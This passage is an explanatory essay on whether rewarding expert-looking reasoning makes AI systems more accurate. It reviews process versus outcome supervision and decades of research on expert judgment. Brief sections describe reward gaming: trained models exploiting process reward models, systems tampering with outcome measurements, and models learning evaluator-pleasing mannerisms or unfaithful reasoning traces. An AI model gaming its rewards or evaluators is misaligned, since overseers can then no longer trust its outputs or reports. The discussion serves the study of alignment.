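# Does Rewarding Expert-Looking Reasoning Make AI Systems More Accurate?

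## What it means to reward reasoning instead of answers

Developers train many AI systems by reward. The system produces some text, a person, a program or another AI system scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Under *outcome supervision*, the score depends only on the result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Under *process supervision*, an evaluator reads how the system reached its answer and scores the reasoning, step by step or as a whole, for logic or care with evidence.

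A developer who chooses process supervision to get better answers assumes that good reasoning leads to right answers, and that rewarding good reasoning will therefore produce more of them. Psychologists have found for decades that human experts can reason in rich, knowledgeable ways and still be no more accurate than simple rules, and AI developers now have their own evidence on whether the assumption holds. Weighing this evidence requires first defining "good reasoning" and working out exactly what a reward does to it.

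### How a model writes its reasoning, and what a reward changes

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given a hard question, current models usually write a lot of intermediate text before they answer. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide the full text into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The model generates the *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, token by token, as it does the answer, and uses the trace as input when it generates the answer.

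The extra text in a reasoning trace helps a model solve problems, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A model does a fixed amount of layered computation to produce each token, however hard the question is. Many problems need a number of steps that can't be set in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last. A trace gets around this limit by letting the model write down a partial result, read it back and continue from there for as long as the problem requires, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper.

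Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train by reward, then changes which traces the model tends to write. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts the same question several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and three are right. The average score is 0.375. Training raises the probability of every token in the three successful attempts in proportion to how far they scored above the average (0.625), and lowers the probability of every token in the other five in proportion to how far they scored below it (0.375). The full method also rescales these amounts by the spread of the scores. Every token in a successful attempt is reinforced equally, so a mistake that happened not to affect the answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

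### Where the reward attaches

That uniform push comes from attaching the reward to the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and hard to cheat when the program that checks the answer is trustworthy, but sparse, since one number for the whole output does not show which steps helped. Prominent published training recipes have mostly used these rewards despite that limitation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct answers and for keeping to a format, without directly considering the content of its reasoning traces, and that Moonshot rewarded Kimi k1.5 in largely the same way.

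A developer can instead score every step, given the question and everything written so far. People rarely have time to mark each line of each attempt, so developers train a second model, a *process reward model*, to predict the mark. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish two kinds of data for training one: annotators' verdicts on whether each step is correct, and estimates of how often attempts succeed when they continue from that step. Process reward models can therefore predict rather different things, depending on their training data. *VeriGate* notes that because these models are themselves trained, they can be biased or miscalibrated, and the model being trained on their scores can learn to exploit them.

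A score can also cover a whole trace, or a long stretch of one, using a written list of criteria. In the evaluation method from *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), an AI judge rates an entire trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a similar list to train a system, and a reward of this kind is called a *rubric reward*. Their system researches a question about the future in segments, and an AI judge marks each segment under five headings (search, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping). Each heading has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The segment's reward is the average on a scale from 0 to 1, or −1 if the segment contains a fatal fault such as an invented fact.

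The judge in that scheme is *outcome-blind*, meaning it never learns whether the event happened. The rating form in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, by contrast, has a slot labelled "gold", the usual name for the reference answer. A judge that can see the answer may adjust its marks for the reasoning to match, and agreement between those marks and the truth would then be weak evidence that it can judge reasoning.

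### Valid, useful and expert-looking

Three pupils try to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms. The first divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. The second crosses out the 6 in both numbers and also gets 1/4. The third writes 16 as 2⁴ and 64 as 2⁷, subtracts the exponents and gets 2⁻³, or 1/8.

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, but the method is invalid. Doing the same with the fours in 14/45 gives 1/5, which is wrong. The talk of exponents looks like the work of someone who knows number theory, but it contains a mistake, because 64 is 2⁶. A fourth pupil might observe that 16 is smaller than 64, so the fraction must be less than one, which is true but barely helps to find the answer. Each of the four has a quality that people sometimes call good reasoning, and whoever designs a reward has to choose which one to reward.

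A step is *valid* if it is correct by the rules of the subject and follows from what came before. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to check this mechanically wherever possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and to treat an evaluator's impression that a step is plausible as weaker evidence.

A step is *useful* if it makes a correct final answer more likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this exact with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage. Write V(s) for the probability that the model ends up right if it continues from the text s, and Q(s, a) for the same probability once it has added the step a. The advantage of the step is then

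A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

To estimate it, they stop the model at each step, have it finish from there many times (50 in most of their experiments) and count the successes. In one competition geometry problem, the model twice checked for a mistake, in very similar words. The first check changed nothing. The second found a sign error in the placement of a point and raised the chance of reaching the correct final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Usefulness in this sense also depends on which model is reasoning. If a strong model will evaluate a logical expression correctly from any starting point, then a step that computes part of the expression has an advantage of zero, even though it is a necessary part of the derivation.

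A step is *expert-looking* if it looks to an evaluator like the work of someone competent. The evaluator may be responding to *process richness*, meaning how much knowledge and detail the reasoning shows, how many cues it draws on, and how elaborately it connects them. Rich reasoning can accompany a good judgment or a bad one. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* that decision-makers can often tell when an explanation sounds detailed or persuasive, but that neither quality necessarily tracks accuracy.

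Experiments have also found correct answers accompanied by faulty reasoning that looks sound. Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models on synthetic school arithmetic in which a program can check each line of the working against the problem. They trained only on valid traces, with problems of up to 15 operations. On new 15-operation problems, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems of 23 operations, longer than any in training, the share was 31.6%. Just over half of those faulty traces had no error in form or arithmetic, so the fault could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. Typically, a step had used the wrong quantity. For example, it might add A to w where the problem called for Q plus w, and still get the right result because A and Q both equaled 21.

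When the same researchers scrambled the opening sentences of each training trace, about a fifth of the text, the model answered as accurately as the one trained on clean data, but none of its traces were valid. A trace can evidently help a model compute an answer without being a valid argument. These models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against assuming that the percentages apply to large ones.

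Reasoning that looks better to readers can be less useful. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of trace as training material. Traces from DeepSeek's R1 model raised accuracy most, although human readers rated them the hardest to follow and the least faithful. Readers gave the best ratings to correct traces generated by an algorithm, which improved accuracy least. An overseer choosing by appearance would therefore have picked the worst training material, though a trace's usefulness for teaching another model is somewhat different from its usefulness within one attempt.

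Reasoning can be sound or unsound, and its answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Reasoning is sound if its steps were justified given what the reasoner knew at the time.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Divides 16 and 64 by 16 and writes 1/4. A careful forecast of rain, and it rains. | Divides correctly, then copies the result as 1/5. A careful forecast of rain, and it stays dry. |
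| **Unsound reasoning** | Strikes out the sixes and writes 1/4. A hunch about rain that comes off. | Misfactors 64 and writes 1/8. A hunch about rain that fails. |

If sound reasoning always led to correct answers and unsound reasoning to wrong ones, it would make no difference whether a developer rewarded reasoning or answers. In mathematics, sound steps can lead to a wrong answer only if there is an error outside the steps. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring the structure of arguments, lists several such errors among its false positives: a false premise followed by valid steps, a misread question, and a correct derivation followed by the wrong choice of option. Correct answers with unsound reasoning are common. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level problems on which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports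 both mismatches in models trained to find routes through mazes. Some wrote a valid trace and then a wrong route, while others wrote an invalid trace and then a correct route.

In forecasting no slip is necessary. The weather will do it.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

*Accuracy* means how well answers or forecasts match the truth once the truth is known, whatever the reasoning behind them. For a question with a single right answer one can count successes. A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so researchers usually score it with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

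Brier score = (f − o)².

If the forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Published scores use two scales. Karvetski and colleagues and Chai and colleagues use the formula above, which runs from 0 to 1. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, adds up the squared gaps for both options, "happens" and "does not happen", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The same 70% forecast then scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. An average of 0.20 is a strong result on the 0-to-2 scale, but on the 0-to-1 scale it is barely better than always forecasting 50%.

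The squaring has a purpose. Suppose an event really has probability p. A forecaster who says f can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when f equals p. Honesty is therefore the best policy, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out that the plain unsquared gap lacks this property. With a true probability of 70%, a forecaster scored on the plain gap expects 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggeration pays. They also offer a way to read the numbers. A Brier score of 0.086, which expert "superforecasters" achieved on one benchmark, is what someone would get by always giving about 71% to things that happen and 29% to things that do not.

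The second term, p(1 − p), reflects luck, and no amount of skill removes it. An ideal forecaster facing 70% events averages 0.21, scoring 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 the other three. This variation averages out over thousands of questions, but the score on any single question is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

Developers can nonetheless train a model directly on the Brier score. The Brier reward in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) is the score of the model's final forecast with the sign reversed. Chai and colleagues object that such a reward credits lucky guesses, penalises well-supported forecasts that turn out wrong, and may take weeks or months to arrive.

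### The 2022 case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument for process supervision starts from questions whose answers arrive late or never. They made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay for Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit. They observe that people already trust plenty of work without having seen it succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the age of the surrounding sediment, with no known answer to check against.

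Half of their case is that results are hard or impossible to collect for some tasks where people want AI's help, such as forecasting decades ahead, making government policy and researching AI safety. Results are much easier to collect for tasks like holding people's attention or persuading them in a short conversation. Training on outcomes alone would therefore make AI good at persuasion well before it was good at judging the long-term effects of a vaccine. If evaluators can assess the steps of the reasoning, they can reward the AI without waiting decades for the outcome.

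The other half concerns gaming. Any outcome that developers can measure is a *proxy*, a stand-in for what they want, and at some point it will fail to separate what seems good from what is good. A capable enough system under pressure to score well will exploit that failure, if necessary by tampering with the instruments that measure the outcome. Stuhlmüller and Byun think this could end in catastrophe once AI systems run much of the economy. They consider supervising the process inherently safer, because people would understand the role of every component.

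Ought conceded that where outcomes are available, one could "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single metric, and worried that this advantage would lead developers to rely on outcomes permanently. That rewarding reasoning produces *more accurate* answers is a further claim, though Ought came close to making it about reviews of scientific literature. It expected correct answers there only from a good process, such as screening for randomised trials with a low risk of bias before drawing any conclusion.

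One commenter on the essay doubted the safety argument. The commenter thought it would be easier to predict the behaviour and failures of a system optimised for a particular outcome in a particular environment than those of an equally capable program of thousands of hand-written lines. On this view, people may do more good by using scarce human supervision to specify the desired outcome better than by using it to specify and improve complicated processes. The advice is most useful where people can specify the outcome better, as with code that must pass tests. For a forecast about 2060, it mostly means choosing a nearer-term proxy, which is open to the essay's original concern about proxies.

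Rewarding reasoning raises a similar worry, because an evaluator's approval of the reasoning can also be measured, and a system can learn to produce it.

### The claim as four premises

The claim under test is that rewarding an AI system for reasoning that looks sound and expert will make its answers more accurate. The argument for this claim requires roughly the following premises.

1. Judges who reason richly are more accurate.
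2. An outcome-blind evaluator can recognise the reasoning that leads to accurate answers.
3. That link survives when the reasoning is rewarded.
4. The written reasoning produces the answer.

"Judges" in the opening premise are people or machines that form a judgment, such as doctors, analysts and forecasting programs. The premise is the reason for modelling a reward on how experts think. Even if it is false, some forms of process supervision could still be sound, because an evaluator might rightly look for something other than richness, such as a correct calculation.

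The premise about recognition concerns whether the evaluator can identify good reasoning. Even if rich reasoning goes with accuracy on average, the evaluator might be responding to length or confidence instead. The evaluator might also spot gross errors reliably but be unable to tell which of two competent arguments will turn out right. Such an evaluator would help a weak system only until the system stopped making gross errors.

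Even if an evaluator's marks track accuracy in a large collection of existing traces, that correlation cannot show whether the marks will still track accuracy after a model is trained on them. The reasoners who produced those traces were not trying to please this evaluator. Training leads the model to write whatever earns high marks, which it can do by reasoning better or by picking up the mannerisms of those who reason well.

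The last premise concerns faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. They propose testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Faithfulness is distinct from validity. A model may faithfully record a bad argument, or write an excellent one for a conclusion it had already reached, in which case a better argument need not bring a better conclusion. The systems that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind would largely have been faithful by design, because they split a task into smaller jobs and passed the result of each to the next. A single model that writes a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be faithful.

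## How human experts can reason richly and still predict badly

Most of the research on whether rich reasoning goes with accuracy is older than language models. Its subjects were doctors, clinical psychologists, admissions committees and political analysts. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) compares two bodies of this research. Cognitive scientists had studied how experts think, and found that they think very differently from novices. Decision researchers had checked experts' predictions against what later happened, and found that experts were often about as accurate as novices.

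Camerer and Johnson open with an invented case in which a fatal disease strikes a large minority of the population and an expensive drug can keep patients alive. Congress decides to give the drug to those whose lives it can extend longest, which only a few specialists can predict. These specialists know the disease better than anyone and could presumably explain each choice at length. If judges who reason richly are more accurate, we can conclude that these specialists would choose well.

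### What experts do differently

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews the evidence on how experts think. Physicists approach a problem through the principle behind it, such as conservation of momentum, while novices notice that it involves an inclined plane. Expert firefighters think about what produced a fire and what may follow, while novices attend to its colour and heat. Chess masters thinking aloud quickly find a few very good moves, while weaker players consider more moves and worse ones. An evaluator reading transcripts of this reasoning could probably pick out most of the experts.

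Whether experts are more accurate depends partly on who counts as an expert. Camerer and Johnson count anyone who has experience making predictions in a field and some professional or social credentials. Larrick and Feiler require superior performance that the person can reproduce, which makes experts accurate by definition. They warn against identifying experts by their style of reasoning, because an astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. We can test whether experts are more accurate only with a definition that doesn't assume it, like Camerer and Johnson's.

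Such experts search selectively. Hambrick (1998), summarising Camerer and Johnson's chapter, reports that experts seem to use less information than novices and to use different facts in different cases. They go straight to the facts they consider diagnostic, which saves time but leads to bad predictions when those facts are only weakly related to the outcome. Selective search complicates the idea of process richness, because using many cues is one mark of a rich process. Larrick and Feiler find no consensus on whether experts use more cues than novices, although experts thinking aloud typically mention more cues and explain themselves more coherently. An expert may well look at only a few facts but discuss each at length.

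Experts also let the meaning of one cue depend on another, which Camerer and Johnson call using a *configural rule*. An admissions officer might consider only applicants who have both good grades and good test scores, whereas a simple formula would let an excellent score make up for a mediocre grade. Configural rules spare the expert from weighting and adding cues, and they fit easily into a story. In one of Camerer and Johnson's examples, a woman hallucinated a raven perched beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist inferred a fantasy that she, like Poe's Lenore, would die or go away and leave her husband alone. The interpretation is learned and specific, and it connects two facts that a formula would have trouble representing, but these qualities don't make it true.

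The same flexibility makes configural rules hard to refute. Six facts about a patient form 15 pairs, so a clinician looking back on a surprising case can usually find some combination that explains it. That combination may fit only that case, so applying it to other patients is riskier.

A third habit is to reason from rare, decisive facts. In the standard example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in the 1950s, a formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema most weeks, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Such facts come up too rarely for a formula to include them. Overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the facts are decisive, and an expert who sees an exception in half of all cases would do better to follow the formula.

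Camerer and Johnson report that experts' knowledge improves their accuracy only slightly. In some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students both predict better than novices, but the professionals do no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. Camerer and Johnson conclude that in some fields training improves prediction but professional experience does not. In those fields, accuracy improves little during the years when an expert's reasoning presumably becomes most distinctive.

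### Clinical judgment against formulas

Meehl started the best-known line of research on this with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines a clinical prediction as one a person makes by thinking the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues, and a mechanical prediction as one that comes from a fixed procedure such as an equation.

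Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, on outcomes that ranged from success at university to violence and reoffending. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, although the formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had. A lack of information evidently doesn't explain why the clinicians were less accurate.

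By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing clinical and mechanical prediction, and the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction was substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two were about equally good. Clinicians were therefore far from useless, but their reasoning seldom produced better predictions than an equation did.

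The result has also appeared outside the clinic. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* describes a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux. It predicts those prices better than expert wine tasters do, even though tasters have an unusually rich vocabulary for explaining their judgments.

These studies compared clinicians' answers without scoring their reasoning, so a perfunctory guess and a carefully argued judgment counted the same. They show that accuracy does not require rich reasoning, since an equation does no reasoning, but they cannot show whether clinicians who reasoned more richly were more accurate than those who reasoned less richly, which is what the premise is about. Later studies came closer to making that comparison.

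### Models that outperform the people they copy

Meehl collected the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and each profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. He had 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience rate every profile from least to most psychotic. He chose this problem because clinicians believed that the difference between the two diagnoses lay in the pattern of the scores and that adding them up would miss it, so configural reasoning should have helped.

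Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings by building a linear regression model of each psychologist. The model multiplied a patient's 11 scores by 11 weights and added up the results, with the weights chosen to best reproduce that psychologist's ratings. A scale that the psychologist relied on heavily got a large weight. The model was not fitted to the true diagnoses, so any information it contained about psychosis had to come from the psychologist's ratings.

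Goldberg then measured how well both sets of ratings correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it copied. Building and testing the models on the same patients could have inflated their accuracy, so Goldberg also built models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

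A gain of 0.03 is small. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others did much better, with a correlation of 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. A linear model of a psychologist leaves out both the random variation in the ratings and anything the psychologist drew from patterns among the scores. In nearly all the groups of patients, Goldberg found signs that those patterns carried a little valid information, so even a small gain from leaving out both means that the random variation lowered accuracy more than the patterns raised it.

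Kahneman and Klein regard such noise as the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. People tire, get distracted and rate the same case differently on different days. Goldberg's figures for the whole group fit this explanation. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, and a model of that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so there was little left for the model to remove.

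In this study, "process" means the statistical relation between 11 scores and a psychologist's rating. Goldberg had no record of what the psychologists were thinking, and a regression can reproduce a person's ratings without describing how the person reached them. But he could separate the part of their judgments that followed a simple rule from their departures from that rule in individual cases. Those departures include much of what makes expert reasoning look expert, and on balance they made the psychologists less accurate.

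### Equal weights, and what experts are good for

Goldberg's models might have worked because they captured each psychologist's expertise in a purer form. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* tested this explanation in 1979, using results from Dawes's earlier work with Bernard Corrigan. For each of five prediction tasks, Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights but fixed the direction in which each cue counted, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

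| What was to be predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
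| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' sense of how much each cue should matter added very little beyond knowing whether the cue raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes explains that changing the weights changes the predictions surprisingly little. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80, even though each gives more weight to a different cue. Equal weights even outperformed regression on three of the tasks, because regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights become reliable.

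In the ellipse task, the experimenters set the true value of each ellipse by a formula. They multiplied each pair of its three features (size, eccentricity and shade of grey) and added the products, so the effect of every feature depended on the others. People learned the task with feedback after every trial. They did well, but linear models of their estimates did better, and an equally weighted sum of the features did better still. A rule that ignored the interactions lost little accuracy, even though configural reasoning was the correct approach.

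The faculty ratings are weaker evidence. The admissions committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The committee had also admitted every student in the sample, which narrows the differences among them, probably most on the qualities the committee was looking for.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the rule that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% correctly, against 72% for the models of their judgments. Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some very skewed financial ratios, and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modelled. Dawes adds that using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80% correctly, which nine of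 the 43 officers beat.

Dawes still thought that experts were good at choosing and coding information, but bad at combining it. The trick, he wrote, was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." His best example resembles Camerer and Johnson's invented disease. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. After all the patients had died, Hillel Einhorn compared the ratings with how long each patient had lived. The overall ratings had practically no relation to survival, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. But the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression combined them.

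Einhorn's study is the most relevant in this tradition to rewarding reasoning step by step. The doctors' observations contained real information about how long the patients would live, so an evaluator who marked them one at a time would have been right to give credit. But the marks would have revealed nothing about the conclusion, because the doctors lost that information when they combined their observations. To catch this, an evaluator would also have to judge the combining step, which experts themselves do badly.

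### More information and more confidence

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp tested whether people judge more accurately when they have more information to reason with. His 32 judges were eight practising clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students. They read about a real young man's life in four parts: a few lines about his circumstances, then his childhood, his education, and his army service and later life. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would have got 20% right.

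Between the first instalment and the last, the share of answers the judges got right rose from 26% to 28%, while the share they expected to get right rose from 33% to 53%.

Oskamp varied how much the judges knew about the young man but did not collect or score their reasons. We can only infer that by the fourth instalment they probably had a much fuller picture of him and could have explained their answers in more detail. The study also used only one case, and nobody did well on it at any stage, so perhaps the questions could not be answered from the file. Even so, the rise in confidence would be worrying, because a reader who took the judges' conviction or command of detail as a sign of accuracy would have trusted them most at the end, when they had barely improved.

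Kahneman had experienced something like it a decade earlier, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He and Klein write that he felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He named the feeling the *illusion of validity*.

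More information and a more explicit process can also make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of every feature visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Reading the list before seeing the photograph made residents more accurate, presumably because they would otherwise have missed some of the features. It made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate. The list was correct but also included irrelevant features, and it seems to have disrupted the experienced doctors' established routine for deciding where to look.

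### Fields where experts predict well

The people in these studies were mostly clinicians and others who predict human behaviour. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, thought differences in the kinds of experts studied explained much of the disagreement between the two research traditions. Decision researchers had concentrated on fields such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists on fields such as physics, and each group had generalised from the experts it had studied.

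Shanteau listed fields where researchers had found that experts perform well, including weather forecasting, astronomy, chess, physics, mathematics, accounting, insurance analysis, and the judging of livestock, soil and grain. He also listed fields where they had found poor performance, including clinical psychology, psychiatry, student admissions, personnel selection, parole decisions, court judgments, intelligence analysis and stockbroking. He put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups, depending on the task. In the fields where experts do well, they tend to judge things rather than people, face similar problems repeatedly, and soon learn whether they were right. This pattern is enough to rule out the view that expert judgment is generally worthless.

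Weather forecasters are the usual example of success. Larrick and Feiler report that when American forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also very well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict. Physicians and pilots have a different advantage, because before they start practicing they can learn from what thousands of predecessors found out.

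Even good forecasters do not necessarily predict better than formulas. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) examined forecasts of temperature and rain. The forecasters were highly accurate, agreed closely with one another and outperformed the forecasting model then in use, but they did only about as well as a linear regression. Accuracy depended far more on what was being forecast than on who made the forecast.

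This makes it risky to compare experts' accuracy across fields by the quality of their reasoning. A meteorologist and a psychiatrist can both give a knowledgeable account of a case, with causes, exceptions and technical detail. Shanteau's evidence suggests that the meteorologist's prediction is much more likely to be accurate, largely because weather is easier to predict than human behavior. Someone comparing only the two accounts couldn't see that difference in predictability.

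Some accurate experts cannot explain their judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. When researchers first asked how they did it, the nurses could not say. Researchers had to question them closely about particular incidents to identify the signs they were using, some of which were new to the medical literature. Before that questioning, the nurses would have scored poorly under a reward for well-explained judgments.

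### Political experts, and the ones who did better

Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting is unusual because it related accuracy to differences in how experts think. Collins summarises the design in *Expert Political judgment*. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

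Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always stays close to the average can be well calibrated but discriminates poorly. On the whole, the experts barely outperformed someone who gave each outcome an equal chance of one in three. They did outperform Berkeley undergraduates, so their knowledge helped somewhat. But more experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones. Experts were also no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it, though they were more confident.

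Experts whom the media sought out made worse predictions than their less prominent colleagues, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The journal reports Tetlock's explanation that the more famous forecasters made more overblown forecasts. It also says that experts become attached to their hunches, as everyone does, and that their knowledge helps them find more support for those hunches. If so, someone can get better at arguing for a forecast without getting better at forecasting, and a reader who looks for well-supported arguments will favour the wrong forecasters.

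Style of thinking, which Tetlock measured mainly with a questionnaire, did separate the better forecasters from the worse ones. He called the two ends of the scale hedgehogs and foxes, terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it to every subject, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine information from different sources even when it conflicts. Foxes are also more ready to remember their mistakes and to see how events could turn out differently. They scored better on both calibration and discrimination. Caution alone wouldn't explain this, because keeping their forecasts near one in three might have improved their calibration but would have worsened their discrimination.

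Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have moved, given the odds the expert had stated beforehand. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If an expert's earlier odds implied dropping from 80% confidence in a theory to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. Some hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident in a view that had just failed. Hedgehogs were also more likely to recall giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, which makes it harder to learn from a mistake.

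Tetlock's finding is the strongest support in the older research for a link between reasoning and accuracy, because he compared people doing the same task and some ways of thinking went with better forecasts. But it supports a narrower claim than the premise. A hedgehog can reason as richly as anyone, with deep knowledge and an elaborate theory that accounts for every detail. The foxes stood out for doubting their theories and revising those that failed, and much of that shows only over time, in how a forecaster responds to being wrong. Tetlock also didn't assign anyone to be a fox, so foxes may differ from hedgehogs in other ways that help them forecast. Teaching a hedgehog to write like a fox might change little besides the writing.

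## Why a richer reasoning process can leave accuracy unchanged

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens. The fact someone wants to know, such as whether a patient is psychotic, is on one side, and the person's judgment of it is on the other. Cues such as test scores and symptoms lie between them, and each cue has one relation to the fact and another to the judgment. In 1964 Hursch, Hammond and Hursch expressed this idea statistically, and Tucker rewrote their result as an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into four parts. The equation can be used to work out how a judge who knows more than a formula, as some of the experts in Goldberg's and Dawes's studies did, can still predict worse.

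### The lens model equation

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the model as two regressions on the same cases. One finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the truth. The other finds the weighted sum that best predicts the judge's answers. Each leaves a remainder that its weighted sum does not explain. The judge's accuracy, taken as the correlation between the judgments and the truth, is then

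accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

- Re is how predictable the world is from the cues. It is the correlation between the truth and its best weighted sum.
- Rs is how consistently the judge uses the cues. It is the correlation between the judge's answers and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- G is how well the judge's weights match the world's. It is the correlation between the two weighted sums.
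- C is what the judge adds beyond a linear rule. It is the correlation between the two remainders, and it is positive if the judge tends to depart from the rule in the same direction as the truth does.

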